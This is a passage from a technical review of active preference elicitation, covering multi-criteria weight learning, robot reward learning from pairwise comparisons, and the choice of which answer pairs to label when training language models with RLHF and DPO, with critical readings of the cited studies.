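For four criteria, the guarantee is that every three answers shrink the largest possible error to at most 0.82 of its previous size. Shrinking it a hundredfold therefore takes up to 69 answers for four criteria and 420 for eight. Halving the range of possible values for one weight at a time takes only 21 and 49, so the new guarantee is cautious.

In a small example from the paper, the true weights are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. At first, any three positive weights that sum to 1 are possible, and these form a triangle. The smallest ball around the triangle has its centre on the edge where the third weight is zero. The first answer rules out 45% of the possible weights, but the second rules out less than a tenth of the rest because it cuts off only a corner. After four answers, about a fifth of the original area remains, whereas four perfect halvings would leave a sixteenth. The middle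 of the remaining region is at roughly 0.28, 0.48 and 0.25, fairly close to the true weights.

Wei and colleagues also simulated 100 customers choosing wireless headsets by price, battery life, comfort and noise cancellation. The algorithm started with no information about whether each feature was good or bad. After about 10 answers, every remaining set of weights had the right signs for all 100 customers, although guaranteeing this had required 39. This is an easy target, since four questions, each varying one feature, would reveal the signs. In a more useful test, the researchers looked for the highest price at which a customer would still choose a new headset over a competitor's under every remaining set of weights. As the number of answers approached 30, this price approached the one they would have set with full knowledge of the customer. The new method generally came closer than the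 2004 method with the same number of answers, and its results varied less between customers.

All of this assumes that the expert never answers wrongly. One wrong answer permanently rules out the true weights. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this and add that complicated questions may make wrong answers more likely.

### Keeping every possibility open

Bayesian methods update probabilities, as in the flat example, so one wrong answer never rules out the true weights. *Preference Construction* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) starts with all weights equally likely and updates them with the Bradley–Terry formula after each answer. The exact update has no closed form, so the method approximates the result with a simpler distribution, which takes less than a second.

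Their model also allows a criterion to matter more in some parts of its range than in others. For example, the first 10 points of image quality may matter more than the last 10. The algorithm divides each criterion's range into up to five segments and gives each segment its own weight. The score is still a weighted sum, so the same methods apply, but eight criteria with five segments each have 40 weights instead of eight.

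Wang and colleagues tested the updating with simulated decision-makers on eight real datasets, which included cities, universities and research units. Each dataset had 14 to 118 options and four to eight criteria. They measured the share of plausible weightings that rank a pair correctly, averaged over all pairs. Depending on the dataset, this share was 84% to 95% after 20 comparisons and 89% to 97% after 80. Quadrupling the number of answers added one to six percentage points, which fits the slow improvement expected under Bradley–Terry noise.

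They also reversed up to 30% of the answers and compared their method with one that slices a polyhedron and discards answers that cause contradictions. With no reversals, slicing was slightly better on seven of the eight datasets. With 30% reversed, the Bayesian method was better on all eight. On the smallest dataset, slicing fell from 96% to 80%, while the Bayesian method fell from 94% to 86%. The test was fairly mild because the researchers reversed only answers about the closest pairs, and mistakes on easy questions would do more damage.

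Wang and colleagues choose questions by using Monte Carlo tree search to approximate a plan for the whole sequence, rather than evaluating only the next question. Before each question, the algorithm simulates many possible sequences of questions and answers, runs more simulations of the promising ones, and picks the question that reduces uncertainty the most on average.

The tests used small problems with 6 to 10 options and two to five criteria, stopping after two, four, six or eight questions. The method left less uncertainty than six other strategies, including random questions and strategies that look one step further ahead, and its lead usually grew with the number of questions. But all three measures of success describe how certain the model was, and one of them is the quantity the search tries to reduce. The experiment doesn't show how often the resulting rankings were right, so it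 is better evidence for efficient questioning than for accuracy.

### Explanations in words

An expert can also say why she prefers an option. MAPLE, a system that Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein introduced in 2024, uses a language model to combine such explanations with ordinary comparisons in one probability distribution over her possible preferences. It then looks for questions that are informative and easy for her to answer.

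A short remark can provide more information than a yes-or-no answer. If an expert has four criteria and all weights are equally likely beforehand, "image quality matters most to me" rules out three quarters of the possibilities, which provides two bits. A full ranking of the four criteria by importance is one of 24 and provides 4.6 bits, which would take at least five error-free yes-or-no answers to obtain.

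Such remarks are also easy to misread, because a weight has meaning only relative to a scale. Someone who says price matters more than speed may be thinking of scanners whose prices differ by a million pounds, and would say the opposite if they differed by a thousand. Comparisons between specific scanners avoid this ambiguity, so they are a useful check on how the language model has interpreted an explanation.

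### Stopping once the best option is clear

Often the expert only needs to know which option to choose. *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (Calvo Pascual and Mazurek, 2026) describes an algorithm for this called ALEC. Unlike the methods above, ALEC estimates a value for each option directly, without learning weights for criteria, and asks the expert for ratios, such as "A is three times as good as B". Each ratio gives more information than a simple choice.

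Comparing 15 options in every possible pair takes 105 judgements. ALEC begins with 15 judgements that link all the options together and uses them to estimate a ranking. It then asks the expert to compare the current leader with the highest-ranked option not yet compared with it. ALEC updates the ranking after each answer, so the leader can change. Once the expert has compared the leader with every other option, ALEC moves on to the option in second place.

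Suppose the expert has compared A with B and B with C, but never A with C. The estimated gap between A and C then contains the errors of two judgements, so its variance is twice that of a single judgement. Asking about A and C directly cuts this to two thirds of a single judgement's variance. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek prove that no other single question reduces the variance of that gap as much. They don't claim that it is always best to focus on the gaps between the leading option and the others.

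To decide when to stop asking questions, ALEC calculates the probability that each other option is better than the current leader by more than a set tolerance, then adds up these probabilities. The sum is an upper limit on the chance that the leader falls short of the best option by more than the tolerance. In the recommended setting, the tolerance is 5% of the best option's value, and questioning stops when the sum falls to 10% or the number of extra comparisons reaches twice the number of options.

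In a worked example with seven drinks, water led after six judgements, with at most a 35% chance that another drink was better. Two more judgements lowered that limit to 5%, for a total of 8 out of 21 possible judgements. The example assumed that the person was fairly consistent.

The main tests used simulated answers with three levels of error. At the highest level, a typical ratio was off by a factor of about 1.6. With 15 options and 45 of the 105 judgements, ALEC found the true best option in 86%, 75% and 65% of runs at the three levels. With all 105 judgements, the figures were 86%, 76% and 68%, so the other 60 added very little. The choice of questions mattered more when there were fewer judgements. With 30 judgements and the highest level of error, ALEC found the best option in 56% of runs, compared with 50% for a fixed order based on the initial ranking and 44% for random questions.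 With two judgements per option, ALEC was also significantly more accurate than an older adaptive rule in five of the six tests with 11 or 15 options, though a modified version of that rule was competitive with ALEC.

The stopping rule cut the number of extra comparisons by 11% to 36%, or by 8% to 24% if the initial judgements are included in the total. The reduction was largest when the answers were most consistent. Between 28% and 70% of the runs stopped because the risk was low enough, and the rest reached the cap. Among the runs that stopped early, the chosen option was more than 5% worse than the best in 0.1% to 9.5% of cases, within the 10% limit.

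This reliability depends on a cautious assumption about how noisy the answers are. When the researchers assumed more consistent answers than they simulated, the share of serious mistakes at the highest error level rose to about 17%. An analyst who doesn't know how consistent an expert is should therefore assume more noise, even though this means asking some unnecessary questions. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek say the main next step is a trial with human decision-makers. The tests of the polyhedral and Bayesian methods above also used only simulated people, so their counts show what is possible when the model of the person is roughly right.

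### When a criterion is missing

All these methods rely on the analyst's list of criteria. Suppose the radiologist also cares about patient comfort, which the list omits, and her true weights are 0.5 for quality, 0.3 for speed and 0.2 for comfort. Between quality and speed alone, the correct weight for quality is 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. Now she compares a scanner that is 10 points better on quality with one that is 10 points faster and 15 points more comfortable. The first gains 0.5 × 10 = 5 points and the second gains 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 15 = 6. She picks the second, and the algorithm wrongly infers that the weight of quality is below 0.5.

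This has the same effect as a slip, but repeating the question won't correct it, because she has a good reason for her answer and gives it each time. A Bayesian method limits the damage by treating the answer as noise, but it assumes that errors are independent. Errors from a missing criterion are not independent, because they recur whenever comfort favours the other scanner.

A missing criterion also limits accuracy, no matter how many answers the expert gives. Suppose the differences between scanners on each criterion are independent and follow the same bell curve. The best possible model without comfort then picks the radiologist's preferred scanner in 89% of pairs, even if she never makes a mistake. If all three criteria had equal weight, the limit would be 80%.

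A missing criterion is harder to spot when it is correlated with a listed one. Suppose comfort is missing from the list, and faster scanners are usually more comfortable because patients spend less time in them. The model then gives speed some of the weight that belongs to comfort. Its weight for speed is wrong, but it still predicts the expert's choices well until a manufacturer offers a scanner that is fast but uncomfortable.

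A wrong assumption about the shape of a criterion can cause similar errors. In an example from Wei and colleagues, a person's satisfaction rises along a curve, but the model approximates it with straight segments. The person prefers a sure gain to a gamble, which fits the model only if more money makes the person less satisfied, and the model does not allow that. In this case the contradiction reveals the problem. Wei and colleagues avoid such errors by asking only about amounts at which the segments meet the true curve, because the approximation is exact there.

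The equivalent remedy for a missing criterion is to show the expert options that differ only in the listed criteria. If the radiologist compares two scanners that differ only in quality and speed, her answers give the right balance between those two, though the final recommendation can still be wrong if the real scanners differ in comfort. The analyst can also set aside a few random pairs of real options to test the model. If the model predicts her choices on these pairs much less well than she agrees with her own earlier answers, something is probably missing, and asking her to explain the choices it got wrong may reveal what it is. When nobody can write the list in advance, a system can learn the criteria from other users' data, as a later section describes.

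Including a criterion that turns out not to matter adds one weight to estimate, which takes only about seven more error-free answers at the precision used here. The expert's answers will show that this weight is close to zero.

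## Teaching a robot what to do by comparing its movements

A robot's movement, like a hospital scanner, can be scored as a weighted sum of known criteria. But people often can't say which criteria make a movement good, or how to combine them. A more flexible reward model can learn this, though it needs more answers.

A mini-golf experiment in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2023) shows the trade-off. The researchers placed eight targets in front of a robot arm and asked each of ten people to give the targets different scores from 2 to 9. The robot had no information about the scores or the targets' locations. It could vary only the speed and angle of its shot, and it learned by showing a person two shots and asking which was better.

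### A weighted sum of hand-made features

The simplest reward model for this game is w₁ × speed + w₂ × angle. For longer movements, engineers choose features such as a car's speed, heading, and distance from the lane centre and from the next car. The robot adds up each feature over the whole movement and only has to learn the weights.

*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) applied this to driving. Its algorithm keeps a probability distribution over the possible weights and searches for the pair of movements whose comparison will remove the most volume from it. This resembles slicing a polyhedron, except that the algorithm must also construct movements the car can physically make. The algorithm found the right weights faster than methods that didn't choose their questions or couldn't construct new movements, and the researchers then tried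 it with real people.

The rule has a flaw. If the two movements are identical, a person picks each one half the time, whatever the weights are. The update then multiplies the probability of every set of weights by one half. Under the rule, this counts as removing half of the volume, the most any question can guarantee. But the robot has learned nothing, because the relative probabilities haven't changed.

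The information-gain rule from the first section gives this question a score of zero. *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2021) tested both rules on people. Fifteen people taught a simulated car and a simulated ball-tossing robot, and twelve taught a physical robot arm. For each robot, they answered 15 questions chosen by each rule. People found the information-gain questions easier on all three robots. They also judged the final behaviour of the two simulated robots, and preferred what the robots had learned from the information-gain questions.

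These ratings show which rule is better but not how well the robot could predict a person's choices. In the mini-golf study, which measured this, the linear model correctly predicted 62% of people's answers to new questions after 15 chosen questions, compared with 50% for guessing.

More answers wouldn't have solved the problem. If a weighted sum scores faster shots higher, the fastest shot scores highest, and the same is true of angle. The highest-scoring shot is therefore always at a corner of the range, and a person whose favourite target is in the middle can never get the shot they want. People rated the linear model's final shot 3.4 on average, on a scale from 1 to 9.

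### Rewards of any smooth shape

A Gaussian process removes this restriction. It is a probability distribution over whole functions, and its main assumption is that similar movements have similar rewards. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues base the similarity of two movements on

exp(−θd²)

where d is the distance between their features and θ sets how quickly the similarity fades. With θ = 1, two shots at a distance of 0.5 have a similarity of 0.78, and two shots at a distance of 2 have a similarity of 0.02. An answer about one shot therefore says a lot about its neighbours and almost nothing about distant shots. The reward can have a peak anywhere, including the middle of the range.

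With this model and 15 questions chosen by information gain, the robot predicted 74% of people's answers, and its final shot got an average rating of 6.9. With 15 random questions, the same model predicted only 62%, though its shot still got 5.1. Flexibility alone improved the shot but not the predictions, while choosing the questions improved both. The Gaussian process with chosen questions did better than the other two methods by a statistically significant margin. But each of the ten people answered only five test questions, so the accuracy figures are based on 50 answers and could easily be several points off.

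The Gaussian process's flexibility becomes a disadvantage when the movement has more features. Dividing each feature's range into ten parts gives 100 combinations for two features and 10 billion for ten. A linear model needs only one weight per feature, while a Gaussian process has to learn the reward separately in each region that matters. In simulations where the true reward was linear, the Gaussian process caught up with the linear model on tasks with two and four features. On a swimming robot with ten features, it was still behind after 200 simulated answers, although it was still improving. An engineer who knows that a weighted sum is roughly right therefore needs fewer answers with a linear model.

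The robot may also need fewer answers if it only has to find one good movement. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues tested a version that always compares its current best guess with another movement, much as ALEC did with the leading option in the previous section. With simulated raters, this narrower search found good movements fastest at first in the driving and swimming tasks. In the driving task, a full search eventually found better ones, probably because the narrower search sometimes skipped the region that held the best movement. A person would have to wait 83 seconds for the full search to choose a question, compared with 0.12 seconds for the narrower search.

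### When the features have to be learned too

Two numbers completely describe a golf shot. For a robot arm opening a drawer, the raw data are the positions of the arm and the drawer at every moment, and someone would have to work out which combinations of them matter. A neural network can learn these combinations instead. It scores every moment, adds up the scores over a short clip, and uses the difference between two clips' totals in the Bradley–Terry formula. The network has to improve its scores for 50 moments using a single answer about two 25-step clips, and the person doesn't say which moments determined their choice.

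Christiano and colleagues showed in 2017 that this works with hundreds of comparisons, from simulated raters or people, on fairly simple tasks such as the backflip in the first section. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues say that learning a neural reward typically takes tens of thousands of comparisons. That estimate is too high for those tasks but about right for harder ones.

Handling objects is harder because the steps depend on one another. A person can't show where a block should go until the arm has learned to pick it up, so early clips contain almost no information about the goal. PEBBLE, a well-known 2021 algorithm, used between 4,000 and 50,000 simulated answers per task on Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. At ten seconds each, 50,000 answers would take a person about 139 hours.

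### Borrowing comparisons from earlier tasks

Much of what the network learns applies to many tasks. Opening a window and opening a drawer, for example, both involve reaching for an object and moving it. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2022) therefore first trains the reward model on earlier tasks, so that it needs new answers only to learn how the new task differs.

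Their method uses model-agnostic meta-learning, which searches for starting weights that are easy to adapt. Let ψ be the network's weights and L(ψ, Dᵢ) the Bradley–Terry loss on the comparisons from task i. Ordinary pretraining would look for the ψ with the lowest total loss over all the tasks. Meta-learning instead minimises

Σᵢ L(ψ − α∇L(ψ, Dᵢ), Dᵢ)

The expression inside the outer brackets gives the weights after one training step of size α on task i. The search therefore favors starting weights that do well after a small adjustment, even if they do badly before it. On a new task, each time new answers arrive, the robot goes back to these starting weights and adapts them to all the answers collected so far. This worked better than continuing from the previous weights.

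The table gives the number of simulated answers for six new tasks.

| New task | PEBBLE | With pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a window, closing a door | 4,000 each | 200 each |
| Unlocking a door, pressing a button | 10,000 each | 500 each |
| Opening a drawer | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| Sweeping a puck into a hole | 50,000 | 2,500 |

With a twentieth of the answers, the robot solved almost all of these tasks nearly every time. The button task was the only one where it did worse than a robot trained on the true reward. PEBBLE learned nothing useful from the smaller number of answers.

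The reduction in human answers depends on a large amount of earlier data. Hejna and Sadigh pretrained on ten tasks with 25 variations each and 6,000 comparisons per variation, or 1.5 million in total. On the six new tasks, the method needed an average of about 15,500 fewer answers per task. If people had to label the pretraining comparisons, the method would reduce the total number of human answers only after about 97 new tasks. Labeling them took almost no effort in the experiment, because a program could label any pair using the simulator's existing reward function for each earlier task. The approach therefore suits a laboratory that has already solved many related tasks. Hejna and Sadigh expect that training from scratch would work better on a task very unlike the earlier ones.

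They also tried the method with people. One user, who already knew the algorithm and the tasks, gave 36 answers for moving a point to a goal, 48 for a simple two-jointed arm, 64 for closing a window and 100 for closing a door. Each session took between 22 minutes and an hour, including the robot's training time. PEBBLE couldn't close the window with the same number of answers. It made some progress with the door, because an arm can slam a door shut without learning to use the handle. Pretraining may have held the robot back on this task by favouring taking hold of the handle first.

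The algorithm chose pairs of clips on which three reward models disagreed. In the human sessions, these clips often looked identical to people, a problem that tests with simulated raters had not revealed. Hejna and Sadigh let people skip such questions, counting each skip as an answer, and made half of the questions random on the window and door tasks. In a further test, four people each gave 48 answers for the two-jointed arm. The results were good when a person agreed with the task's true reward at least 75% of the time, and got worse below that.

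A physical robot arm gave weaker results. Hejna and Sadigh trained it in simulation, using 200 simulated answers for reaching a point and 2,000 for pushing a block, and then tested it on a real table. On average, its hand stopped about 6 centimetres from the target, and the block ended up 6 or 19 centimetres away, depending on the goal. PEBBLE was further off in each case. They had defined success as within 2.5 centimetres for reaching and 5 for pushing, so even the better method's average errors were too large to count as success.

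### Tracking uncertainty inside a network

Pretraining reduces how much the model has to learn from the answers. The other option is to choose better questions, but the information-gain rule does this by comparing a range of plausible reward models, which is hard to get from a neural network. Training several networks is slow. A full probability distribution over the weights is too large, because a network with 5,000 weights would need a table of 25 million numbers to record how the uncertainties in those weights are related.

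*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) avoids this with PreferenceEKF, a method that tracks uncertainty in only 200 directions and so needs a table of 40,000 numbers.

1. The algorithm collects eight answers and trains one network on them, saving 200 snapshots of its weights along the way.
2. It finds the directions in which the weights moved during this training. From then on, it describes any network by 200 numbers z, and recovers the full weights as θ = Az + θ₀, where θ₀ is the final snapshot and A holds the directions.
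3. It starts with a bell-shaped distribution over z. To choose a question, it draws 100 values of z, turns each one into a network, and finds the pair of clips with the highest information gain among 150,000 candidates.
4. It updates the distribution with the new answer and returns to step 3.

The algorithm updates its estimate with an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a moving object from noisy measurements. Here the object is the network and each measurement is an answer. After each answer y (1 or 0), the filter moves its estimate by K(y − p), where p is the predicted probability. The factor K is large when the algorithm is uncertain about z and when a change in z would strongly affect the prediction.

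Suppose there is only one direction, with a variance of 0.07, and the measurement noise is also 0.07, as in the paper. Suppose also that a change of 1 in z changes the difference between the two clips' rewards by 4. If the algorithm predicted a 50% chance of the answer it got, K is 0.5, so the estimate moves by 0.25 and the variance halves. If it had predicted 95%, K would be 0.18 and the estimate would move by only 0.009. An answer the algorithm expected therefore barely changes the estimate. The filter is fast because it uses each answer only once.

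Zhou and Biyik tested the method on 12 simulated tasks, including walking, moving through a maze and twirling a pen. A simulated rater answered 68 questions per task, counting the first eight, and gave the wrong answer 5% to 15% of the time. The study compared four other ways of representing uncertainty:

- an ensemble of five separately trained networks
- dropout, which switches off random parts of one network to get varied predictions
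- the Laplace approximation, which fits a bell curve around the trained weights
- Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws many plausible versions of the network's last layer

The measure of success was how quickly the model learned to give high probability to the rater's answers on unseen pairs. Both columns of the table show differences in this measure, and higher numbers mean faster learning.

| Method | Chosen minus random questions | PreferenceEKF's lead |
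|---|---|---|
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01, not significant | – |
| Ensemble | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Dropout | −0.02, not significant | 0.25 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Last-layer sampling | 0.03 | 0.01, not significant |

PreferenceEKF clearly beat three of the four other methods and tied with the fourth, last-layer sampling, which took 13 hours to run compared with 12 minutes for PreferenceEKF. Surprisingly, although PreferenceEKF was designed to make question selection practical, its chosen questions were not significantly better than random ones (first row). Most of its advantage seems to come from learning more from each answer. The ensemble gained the most from chosen questions but still did worse than PreferenceEKF.

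The rule for selecting pairs also mattered. PreferenceEKF did no better than with random pairs when it chose those on which its networks disagreed most, or those whose answers were hardest to predict. Christiano and colleagues also had weak results with disagreement in 2017.

The researchers also used the learned rewards to train policies from recorded movements. All the methods produced policies of similar quality, about as good as those trained on the true reward or slightly worse, so the better reward models didn't visibly improve the robot's behaviour. The recordings also supplied many useful movements in advance, so the 68 answers here aren't comparable with the thousands that PEBBLE needed for an arm that started without any.

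The second test replaced the simulated rater with existing labels from many real people. None of the methods predicted these labels well, and none did better with chosen questions than with random ones. Zhou and Biyik suggest that the raters wanted different things, which a distribution with a single peak can't represent. They designed the method for one person, but didn't test it with one real person's answers.

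### Getting more from each interaction

Another way to save time is to ask for a demonstration, which can carry much more information than a yes-or-no comparison, even if it is clumsy. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues gave a robot one demonstration before the comparisons began. With simulated people, one demonstration and ten comparisons taught the robot as much about the weights as comparisons alone did with 30 in a driving task, 35 in a lunar landing task and 20 with a robot arm. One demonstration thus replaced 10 to 25 comparisons. With the arm, three demonstrations worked less well than one. Good demonstrations are hard to give on an arm, and several poor ones made the robot too confident in the wrong weights.

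In their study, 15 people judged that the robot did the task better after learning from one demonstration and 15 comparisons than after learning from five demonstrations. Many participants had trouble steering the arm, but they didn't find the mixed method easier to use, partly because each question took about 45 seconds to generate.

People can also explain a choice. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) describes a robot that asks which of two movements is better and which feature mattered. In simulations and in a driving study with people, the robot learned faster than it did from comparisons alone.

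Comparative language feedback lets the person say how a movement should change, such as "stay further from the stove". A pretrained network maps remarks and movements into the same space, where a remark gives the direction of better movements. The person doesn't need to know the robot's features, but the network needs its own training data to learn what the remarks mean.

An interactive visualiser from Aalto University and its partners groups similar movements on an overview of everything the robot has tried, so the person can compare whole groups instead of two clips. If the person judges one group of five movements better than another group of five, that gives 25 pairs for training. These pairs all come from one judgement, so they aren't independent, and some will be wrong if quality varies within the groups.

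In-Context Preference Learning goes furthest in replacing answers with existing knowledge. A language model reads a description of the task and writes several reward functions as computer code. The simulator trains a policy with each one, and a person watches the results and picks the best and the worst. The language model then uses those choices to write better code. With six videos there are 30 ways to pick a best and a worst, so each round can provide up to 4.9 bits of information. Most of the knowledge of what walking or jumping involves comes from the language model, and the person only has to correct it. In exchange, the method needs more computing, because each round trains several policies from scratch.

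## Choosing which answers to label when training a language model

In the robot experiments, choosing the questions sometimes helped and sometimes made no difference. The evidence for language models is also mixed. In March 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind matched the results of 200,000 comparisons with fewer than 20,000, partly by choosing which pairs of answers to label. In April, researchers in South Korea and Canada found that chosen pairs were no better than random ones and took far longer to select.

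### Matching 200,000 labels with fewer than 20,000

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, started with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that could already follow instructions but had no training on preferences. They had 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as coding, maths, science and summarising, and each prompt gave one comparison. The simulated rater was a reward model that used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model, and had learned from real human feedback. It scored both answers and picked one at random, using the Bradley–Terry probabilities for those scores.

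The algorithm repeats four steps.

1. For each prompt in a batch of 64, the policy writes 16 answers, which form 120 possible pairs.
2. A reward model predicts the rater's choice for every pair. It does this 100 times, using 100 small networks that sit on top of one shared language model.
3. The algorithm sends the rater the pair on which the 100 predictions vary most.
4. After 64 choices, it updates the reward model and then the policy, and moves on to the next batch.

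Each small network has a part with fixed random weights and a part that learns. The fixed parts make the networks' predictions differ at first, and training brings the predictions together where there are labels. Wide disagreement therefore suggests that the labels so far don't determine the prediction. The extra networks add well under 5% to the size of the reward model, so training them takes much less compute than training 100 separate reward models.

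Suppose half of the 100 networks predict a 90% chance that the rater will prefer answer A and the other half predict 10%. The variance is 0.16, and the rater's choice will show which half is closer to the truth. If all the networks predict 50%, the variance is zero, so the algorithm avoids pairs that every network predicts to be a close call, as the information-gain rule does.

One prompt in the paper is to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The pair of answers with the least disagreement was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing, and the pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral."

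A known problem with continual updating is that performance rises for a while and then collapses. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to the policy's training signal for each answer. If the reward model gives A a 70% chance of beating B, the usual signal is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 for A and −0.2 for B, so training makes A more likely and B less likely with equal force. Adding a constant of 0.05 changes the signals to 0.25 and −0.15. The paper shows that this works better than lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier version of the policy, but it doesn't explain why. A plausible reason is that making an answer less likely moves probability to other text that nobody has checked, so a policy that trains mostly on what to avoid can gradually start producing nonsense.

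### Separating continual updating from choosing pairs

The algorithm differs from the standard route in two ways, because the models keep updating as labels arrive and the algorithm chooses the pairs. Asghari and colleagues compared four versions to separate the two effects:

- **Offline:** the starting model writes all the answers, and the policy trains only after all the labels are in.
- **Periodic:** after every 25,600 labels, the researchers train a new reward model and a new policy from scratch, and the new policy writes the next answers.
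- **Online, random pairs:** both models update after every 64 labels, and the rater sees two random answers out of the 16.
- **Online, chosen pairs:** the same, except that the rater sees the pair with the most disagreement.

The other three versions did much better than the offline one, and the one with chosen pairs did best. Updating helps because the policy soon writes better answers than the starting model, and labels on the old answers provide little information about how to choose between the new ones.

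Comparing the two online versions shows how much choosing pairs adds. The researchers conclude that updating and choosing each bring very large gains, but they show the separate gains only as curves. Their tenfold figure compares online training on chosen pairs with offline training, so it includes the gain from continual updating and overstates the benefit of choosing pairs alone.

The paper also predicts that the new algorithm would need only a million labels to match offline training on a billion, a thousandfold saving. This is an extrapolation. The researchers fitted each algorithm's win rate against the starting model with the curve

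w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b)

where n is the number of labels. The constant a is the number at which the policy would only tie with the starting model, and b sets how quickly its remaining losses shrink as n grows. If b₁ belongs to the new algorithm and b₂ to offline training, setting the two curves equal shows that the saving grows in proportion to

n^(b₁/b₂ − 1)

For the saving to rise from 10 times at 20,000 labels to 1,000 times at a million, b₁ must be about 2.2 times b₂. If it were only 1.8 times b₂, the saving at a million labels would be about 230 times, so a modest error in the fitted curves changes the prediction a lot. A saving of 1,000 times also means that the offline version would need a billion labels to match a million, which is 5,000 times as many as it received. The curve assumes that both win rates keep rising towards 100%, but Hou and colleagues found that policies stop improving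 much sooner.

The tenfold saving was measured, but other laboratories can't easily check it because the paper deliberately leaves out details needed to reproduce it. The result also comes from a rater with one fixed set of preferences that follows the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. In the robot study that used labels from many real people, however, chosen questions were no better than random ones.

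### No consistent gain over random pairs

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) tested selection with online DPO, which has no separate reward model. The tests used four language models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters and three sets of 10,000 examples on harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions.

One selection rule first picks the prompts for which the answers of the model being trained are least predictable. Among those prompts, it then picks the pairs of answers with the largest gap in implied reward, which DPO calculates from how much more likely an answer has become since training began.

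The researchers used several models as raters: DeBERTa, a small older reward model; Beaver, a safety reward model; an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model; and GPT-5 in three sizes. In each run, one rater supplied the labels and later compared the trained policy with the starting model. The researchers also used seven standard benchmarks to check whether the policy had lost general ability.

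The table shows results for six of the 27 combinations of task, judge and model. Each figure is an average over several runs, and the benchmark columns show the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Task, judge and model | Win rate, random pairs | Win rate, chosen pairs | Benchmarks, random pairs | Benchmarks, chosen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
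| Harmlessness, Beaver, Gemma-2B | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa, Gemma-2B | 78.9% | 97.4% | −12.4 | −0.4 |
| Helpfulness, Skywork, Llama-3.2-3B | 92.5% | 72.0% | −1.6 | −0.4 |
| Instructions, GPT-5, Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Instructions, DeBERTa, Llama-3.2-3B | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.1 | −9.4 |

Random pairs gave a higher average win rate than chosen pairs in 17 of the 27 combinations. Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs, so this is stronger evidence that choosing pairs didn't help than that it hurt. With GPT-5 as the judge, though, the policy trained on chosen pairs was no better than the starting model.

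Selection was also slow. A cycle of choosing pairs and updating the policy took 181 seconds, about 20 times as long as the 9 seconds for random pairs, because the algorithm had to generate and score many more answers. The delay matters most when the rater is a fast model. A person who spends a minute on each comparison needs about an hour for a batch of 64, so three more minutes of computing would hardly be noticeable.

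The clearest benefit was with Gemma-2B on the harmlessness task. Some runs with random pairs collapsed, which lowered the average benchmark score by about 10 points, while runs with chosen pairs kept the model's abilities. Oh and colleagues suggest that selection may reduce the risk of collapse in fragile models, but their results on general instructions make this less convincing. In those tests, a collapse occurred on Llama-3.2-3B with the DeBERTa judge when the pairs were chosen, but not when they were random. With the Skywork judge, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-1.7B lost more than 9 points on average under both methods.

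A high win rate can be misleading. In one of the collapsed runs, Gemma-2B's win rate rose above 70% as it trained against the Beaver judge, while its average answer shrank from 206 characters to 59 after 200 steps and to nothing after 500. An empty answer can't be harmful, so a judge that scores only harmlessness may rate it higher.

### Whether the selection rule explains the conflict

The DeepMind algorithm selects pairs on which its predictions disagree, while Oh and colleagues selected pairs with a large predicted gap between the two answers. When the gap is large, the model can often already predict which answer will win. If it gives one answer a 95% chance of winning and that probability is accurate, the label provides only 0.29 bits of information on average.

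Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, found the same weakness when they tested the large-gap rule on summarising Reddit posts and answering long questions. The rule did well with Gemma-2B but fell below random selection with Llama-2-7B. They suggest that early in training, when the implied rewards are poor, the model ranks many large-gap pairs the wrong way round, and correcting these is useful. Later, it ranks most of them correctly, so labelling them teaches it little.

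Their own rule estimates how a label would change the policy. For each answer, the algorithm calculates the gradient, which is the direction in which the policy's weights would have to move to raise that answer's implied reward. It subtracts one answer's gradient from the other's to get g, the direction in which a label on the pair would push the policy, and chooses the pair with the largest

√(gᵀ V⁻¹ g)

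The matrix V records the directions that earlier labels have covered. Suppose ten labels have pushed the policy in one direction and one label has pushed it in another, all with equal strength. A new pair in the first direction then scores 0.32, and a new pair in the second scores 1. The rule therefore favours pairs unlike those the policy has already trained on.

In each round, the algorithm chose 50 pairs from 3,000 candidates. Lin and colleagues report higher average rewards than with random selection on both tasks and for all three models (2, 4 and 7 billion parameters). A reward model both supplied the labels and measured the results. The gaps between selection methods were smaller for larger models, and Lin and colleagues expect little difference when labels are very noisy. The mathematical justification for the rule applies to very wide, fully connected networks, and nobody has completed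 the proof for the transformers that language models use.

ActiveDPO shows that a better selection rule can beat random choice even without a separate reward model. Ji, He and Gu, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, also matched ordinary DPO with about half as many labels. So the choice of rule explains part of the conflict, but not all of it, because in another 2026 experiment a large-gap rule did very well and a rule much like DeepMind's did badly.

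### When the best questions make poor training examples

That experiment, *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), used 30 different language models to answer each of about 60,000 prompts. A selection rule picked two answers per prompt. A language-model judge then graded both from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions, and the answer with the higher average was marked as preferred. The researchers used these comparisons to train an 8-billion-parameter policy with DPO and, separately, a reward model.

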